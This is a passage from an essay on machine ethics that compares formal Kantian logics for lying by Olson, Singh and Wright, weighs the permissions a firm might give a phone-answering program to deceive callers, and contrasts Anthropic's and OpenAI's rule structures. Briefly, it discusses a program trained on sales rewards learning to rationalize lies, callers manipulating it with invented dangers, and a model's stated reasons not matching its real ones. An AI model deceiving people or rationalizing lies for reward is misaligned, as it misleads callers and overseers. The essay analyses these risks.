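The main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay a loan. Olson assumes that at least one other person wants money to travel. The proof runs roughly as follows:

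1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
2. At least one other person in that world therefore makes a false promise.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them, so nobody in that world believes such promises.
4. A promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, so Karli's promise would not bring in any.
5. By acting on her maxim, Karli treats her promise as a way of getting money. She therefore wills both that it works and that it doesn't, and the maxim fails.

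The premise in line 3 is false in the real world, where people default on loans every day and banks keep lending. Olson, citing Powers, accepts that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

The false premise also causes problems for honest borrowers. Suppose the machine has a record of one false promise to repay, made by anyone. Line 3 then implies that nobody believes such promises, so an honest borrower can't raise money by promising to repay it either. Her maxim seems to fail for the same reason as Karli's.

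The premise also leaves no room for exceptions. Suppose a woman needs bus fare to escape from a violent husband, and gets it from him by falsely promising to pay it back. Many people would think the lie justified. But on Olson's premise, her one false promise would stop everyone from believing anyone who asks for a loan. The machine therefore cannot represent a world that contains both justified false promises and a working practice of lending.

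A premise about most promises would fit the facts better. Karli's maxim would still fail if enough people want travel money, and the woman's would pass because few people are in her position. But few people need to replace a stolen green bicycle, so the maxim of a borrower who wants money for that would pass too. To avoid this, the machine would have to treat the husband's violence as relevant to whether his wife may deceive him, and the colour of a bicycle as irrelevant. In Herman's account, this distinction comes from the rules of moral salience.

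### Why a blanket default is not a presumption

Olson adds a default assumption that if the machine cannot prove a maxim permissible, the maxim is impermissible. Like a presumption, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, but it applies to every maxim. Herman's presumptions apply only to kinds of action whose general maxim has failed the test, such as deceiving people out of self-interest. On Herman's view, nobody needs a justification to water a plant, but a machine following Olson's default could not water one unless it could prove that doing so was permissible.

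The machine might not be permitted to leave the plant alone either. Olson defines an action as obligatory for some purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Suppose the machine can prove neither that watering the plant is permissible nor that leaving it dry is. Both are then impermissible by default, so under Olson's definition both are also obligatory. The machine faces a dilemma because it has too little information, even though nothing is morally at stake.

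Olson could reply that this should rarely happen, because the logic makes a maxim permissible whenever no contradiction follows from it. But in a logic this expressive, no procedure can always establish that no contradiction follows. A real machine would have to stop searching at some point and fall back on the default.

### Wright's rightful machines

Singh and Olson test one maxim at a time, so their method does not settle what a machine should do when two obligations conflict. Ava Thomas Wright, who reads Kant's 1797 essay as describing a legal duty of truthfulness, thinks the machine shouldn't settle such conflicts at all.

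In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) argues that designers should start with what Kant called duties of right, which a state may enforce, and leave duties of virtue for later. Duties of right are more precise, and a machine can comply with them whatever its motives, so its designers needn't decide whether it could ever act freely. People also disagree about ethics, and Wright warns of machines that "paternalistically manage human affairs" in the service of one group's ideals.

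Duties of right take priority over ethical duties. For example, a bystander on a footbridge could stop a runaway trolley and save five people by pushing a large man onto the track. The man has a legal right not to be killed for other people's benefit, so the bystander may not push him, even if the bystander thinks that doing so would be ethically better. The driver of the trolley, who must hit either five people or one, has legal duties to all six. Wright holds that a public authority must decide which of these duties applies, and that the decision may reasonably differ from place to place.

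Legislators can create such conflicts by accident, as when one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids them to stop outside military bases, and somebody puts up a stop sign outside a base. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright discusses a case where a child has killed someone, one statute requires punishing killers, and another forbids punishing minors. A cautious nonmonotonic reasoner accepts only what follows on every consistent way of applying the rules. It can conclude that a minor has killed someone, but it can't determine whether to punish her. Wright wants the logic to set out the consistent options and require a choice between them, because a court can't leave the question open.

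In a master's thesis also called *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) applies this method to a witness who could prevent harm by lying under oath. The program has three rules:

- A witness must tell the truth.
- Anyone may lie to prevent harm.
- Anyone must lie to prevent harm.

Any of these rules can give way to the others. There are eight combinations of rules that might give way, but only three are consistent and produce a ruling. Under one, the witness must tell the truth; under another, the witness may lie; and under the third, the witness must lie. The program lists all three and shows which rules give way in each. A court then chooses one, and the programmer writes its decision into the rules, for example as a clause that nobody may lie to prevent harm if the lie is perjury. Wright thinks Kant would have made the duty of truthful testimony strict from the start, so that only the other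 two rules could give way.

Wright developed this method partly in response to Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who programmed the murderer case in 2007. In one version, Ganascia's program contained the rule that a lie is worse than any other act except murder. Wright objects that the results merely reflect what Ganascia wrote into the program. The same objection applies to Singh's premises about trust. Wright avoids it by having Wright's own program display the conflict and leaving the decision to a court.

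This is a good way to treat perjury, but Wright's rules are not presumptions in Herman's sense. They start on equal terms, so truthfulness has no advantage until a court gives it one, and each decision becomes a listed exception. Most lies also never reach a court, so no judge will rule on whether, for example, Ruth may tell a curious colleague that Ana isn't pregnant.

### What a presumptive reasoner would need

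None of these systems carries out Herman's account in full. What a machine would need in order to do so is an inference from her theory, since her agents are people. It would need at least four things:

- a way of recognizing morally relevant facts
- maxims that state the reasons for acting
- a burden of proof that applies to some kinds of action and not others
- a record of what rebutted what

Singh says that the system does not recognize relevant facts and needs another program to turn situations into maxims. In Singh's example, a military drone could bomb a weapons factory, but the shrapnel would probably hurt civilians in the hospital next door. Someone has to turn this into a maxim, such as bombing a factory beside a hospital during a war to bring peace sooner. If the maxim leaves out the hospital, the verdict can be worthless even if the proof is flawless. Olson makes a similar point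 about murder, which the logic might permit if somebody described it only as destroying a collection of cells.

A language model could write these descriptions. Kilov and colleagues found that distractions barely change which features models list, although other researchers found that distractions can change models' moral choices. This suggests using a language model to list the features and a separate logic to derive what follows from them, since distractions can't affect the derivation.

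But when a language model translates a case into logic, it may also settle the moral question. This happened when GPT-4o repaired the argument about the feverish patient for Farjami and colleagues, so a person would need to check the translation.

Stating a machine's reasons is also harder than it looks. Olson proves that never helping anyone, for the sake of leisure, is impermissible, and derives a duty to help somebody. But the logic reverses the action and keeps the purpose, so Karli's duty is to help someone in order to have leisure. A Kantian would want her to help because the other person needs it.

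Herman's rule that self-interest never rebuts a presumption also needs adapting. A phone assistant may have no interests of its own, but it has a task, and its owner has a business. If it deceives a customer to complete a sale, it is treating deception as a routine means to an end, which the maxim's failure ruled out. The natural extension of Herman's view is that neither the machine's task nor its owner's profit can justify a lie. Applying this rule requires knowing the machine's actual reason. Singh's and Olson's systems receive the reason as an input. A language model can write out a reason, but that reason may not be what produced its answer.

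The burden of proof needs a standard of sufficiency, and Herman's 2024 lecture doesn't supply a clear one.

Isabelle can list the facts used in a proof, and Wright's program lists the rules that have given way. A presumptive reasoner should also record whether the reason behind a rule was undercut or outweighed, since that affects what anyone owes the deceived person afterwards.

### Four permissions

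Even if a machine could do all this, it wouldn't follow that people should let it act on the result. Suppose the firm where Ruth and Ana work installs a program to answer the phone and gives it a presumption against deceiving callers. Ana's violent former husband rings to ask whether she works there. The firm could give the program any of four permissions:

1. To flag the presumption. The program keeps to the rule and sends Ruth a note that there may be a reason to set it aside.
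2. To refer the case. The program puts the caller on hold and lets Ruth decide.
3. To rebut within set limits. The program may deceive a caller, but only for reasons that the firm has approved in advance.
4. To rebut freely. The program may deceive a caller whenever it finds a sufficient reason.

Flagging is the safest option. The program tells the husband, truthfully, that it gives out no information about staff, and Ruth learns that he has called. If the concern was unfounded, she has lost a minute. Over time, the firm could also learn from the notes where its rule causes trouble. But if the refusal confirms the husband's suspicion, the note comes too late to help Ana. Ruth may also stop reading the notes if she gets forty a day. And a program that can only flag still follows a rule without exceptions, even if the firm calls that rule a presumption.

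Referring the call can prevent the harm. Ruth knows about Ana's marriage, and she can ask Ana what she wants. She can also take responsibility for the decision. Herman thinks that someone who departs from a default rule takes responsibility for the harm if she has judged wrongly, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a phone program to do that. Wright's argument that an authority should settle conflicts also supports referral, although Ruth is not a court and her decision binds nobody else.

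Referring the decision to Ruth causes a delay, and the husband may guess from being put on hold that Ana is there. Ruth may also be busy and approve whatever the program suggests. Or she may have a bad reason of her own. If the caller is Ana's customer and Ruth wants the commission, the program has given the decision to the person the presumption should restrain. The firm could reduce this risk by requiring Ruth to give a reason and having the program reject reasons based only on her own gain or the firm's.

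The firm could limit rebuttal to listed cases, such as callers whom a court has ordered to stay away from an employee. The program can check a list immediately, and the firm can test it beforehand. But this list would miss a violent man who is not yet under a court order.

The firm could instead limit which reasons justify deception. The program could deceive a caller only if he wants the truth to harm someone, and never to make a sale or to spare someone's feelings. This is closer to Herman's account and would cover the violent man without a court order. It would also stop the program from misleading Ana's sister about their mother's illness. But the program would have to judge a stranger's intentions from a short phone call, and the firm would have to say how sure the program must be.

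Free rebuttal comes closest to what Herman expects of a mature moral agent, who doesn't need a list. It would help most if an emergency arose that the firm had not imagined and Ruth wasn't available. If machines come to recognize relevant facts more reliably than tired people do, the case for free rebuttal will be stronger.

The first objection is that the program may rationalize. Kant thought people reason their way out of strict moral laws because they want to. A program may not want anything, but if its designers reward it for completed sales, it could still learn to produce justifications for whatever completes them. Someone skilled at argument can find a moral-sounding reason for almost any lie, so being able to state a justification proves little.

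Callers can manipulate the program as well. Anyone who knows that it makes exceptions for people in danger can invent a danger. Excluding self-interest gives some protection, because a caller can't win an exception by offering the firm money, but he will offer a moral story instead. Unlike the murderer in Kant's example, who has one conversation with the householder, a caller can ring fifty times, changing his story until one version works. He could also claim that Ana is the violent one and ask the program to deceive her.

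The number of copies also matters. A householder who misjudges a visitor wrongs one person. If ten thousand firms use the same program, and it mistakes angry creditors for violent husbands, it will make that mistake at every firm until somebody notices. The designers can then correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with householders.

Copying also gives the universalization test a practical use, because thousands of copies of a program act on the same maxim. If they all say "nobody of that name works here" whenever a caller sounds threatening, such callers will soon learn to ignore the answer, and a lie that would have protected Ana if one receptionist had told it will stop working. Before allowing a justification, designers should therefore ask whether it would still work if every copy acted on it, and record what they conclude.

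The presumption reading clearly allows a machine to flag and to refer, since neither breaks the rule. It can also support limited rebuttal where the reason against lying is undercut, as with a caller who wants Ana's whereabouts in order to hurt her, provided the firm can show that the program reliably recognizes such callers. It gives little support to free rebuttal. The reading lets a sufficient reason set a principle aside, but it does not specify who may judge whether a reason is sufficient. Herman's own standard is also least clear in the conflicts where free rebuttal would matter most.

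### Fixed rules and defaults at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the largest AI companies have published documents that separate fixed rules from matters of judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access Claude models. Anthropic mostly chooses to cultivate good judgment in these models rather than give them clear rules and decision procedures, and it compares Claude to an experienced senior professional who doesn't work from a rigid checklist. For most situations, the document sets out factors and priorities for Claude to weigh.

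Claude also has "hard constraints", which are things it should never do. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the example of helping with biological weapons. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it explained that firm rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore keeps them for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

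A hard constraint is a principle without exceptions, while weighing factors to reach an overall judgment is closer to Ross's method than to Herman's. This comparison is only structural and doesn't make the document Rossian or Kantian. A presumption against deceiving third parties would fall between a hard constraint and a factor to be weighed.

The reasons for hard constraints are weaker for ordinary lies. Someone who talks a model into helping with a biological weapon may cause thousands of deaths, so it makes sense for the model to refuse even when the argument sounds convincing. Everyday deception is a better candidate for a presumption, because a mistaken lie on the phone is usually much less serious and an exceptionless rule against lying could endanger someone like Ana.

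Anthropic also calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. Failures of training may therefore lead Claude to break even a rule that is written to allow no exceptions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidance on how its models should behave, divides rules by who may change them. In the February 2025 version, some rules applied whatever anyone asked, while others were defaults that developers or users could override. The rule against lying to users was a default, which OpenAI, a developer or a user could override with explicit instructions.

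Lifting a default in this way is different from rebutting a presumption. A user who asks the model to lie to her, perhaps as part of a game, doesn't have to give a reason. Her permission is enough because she is the one it will deceive, much as Mia can release Sam from his promise. A developer who tells the model to deceive customers is lifting the default on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it. On Herman's view, neither the developer's instruction nor an excellent business reason would be enough.
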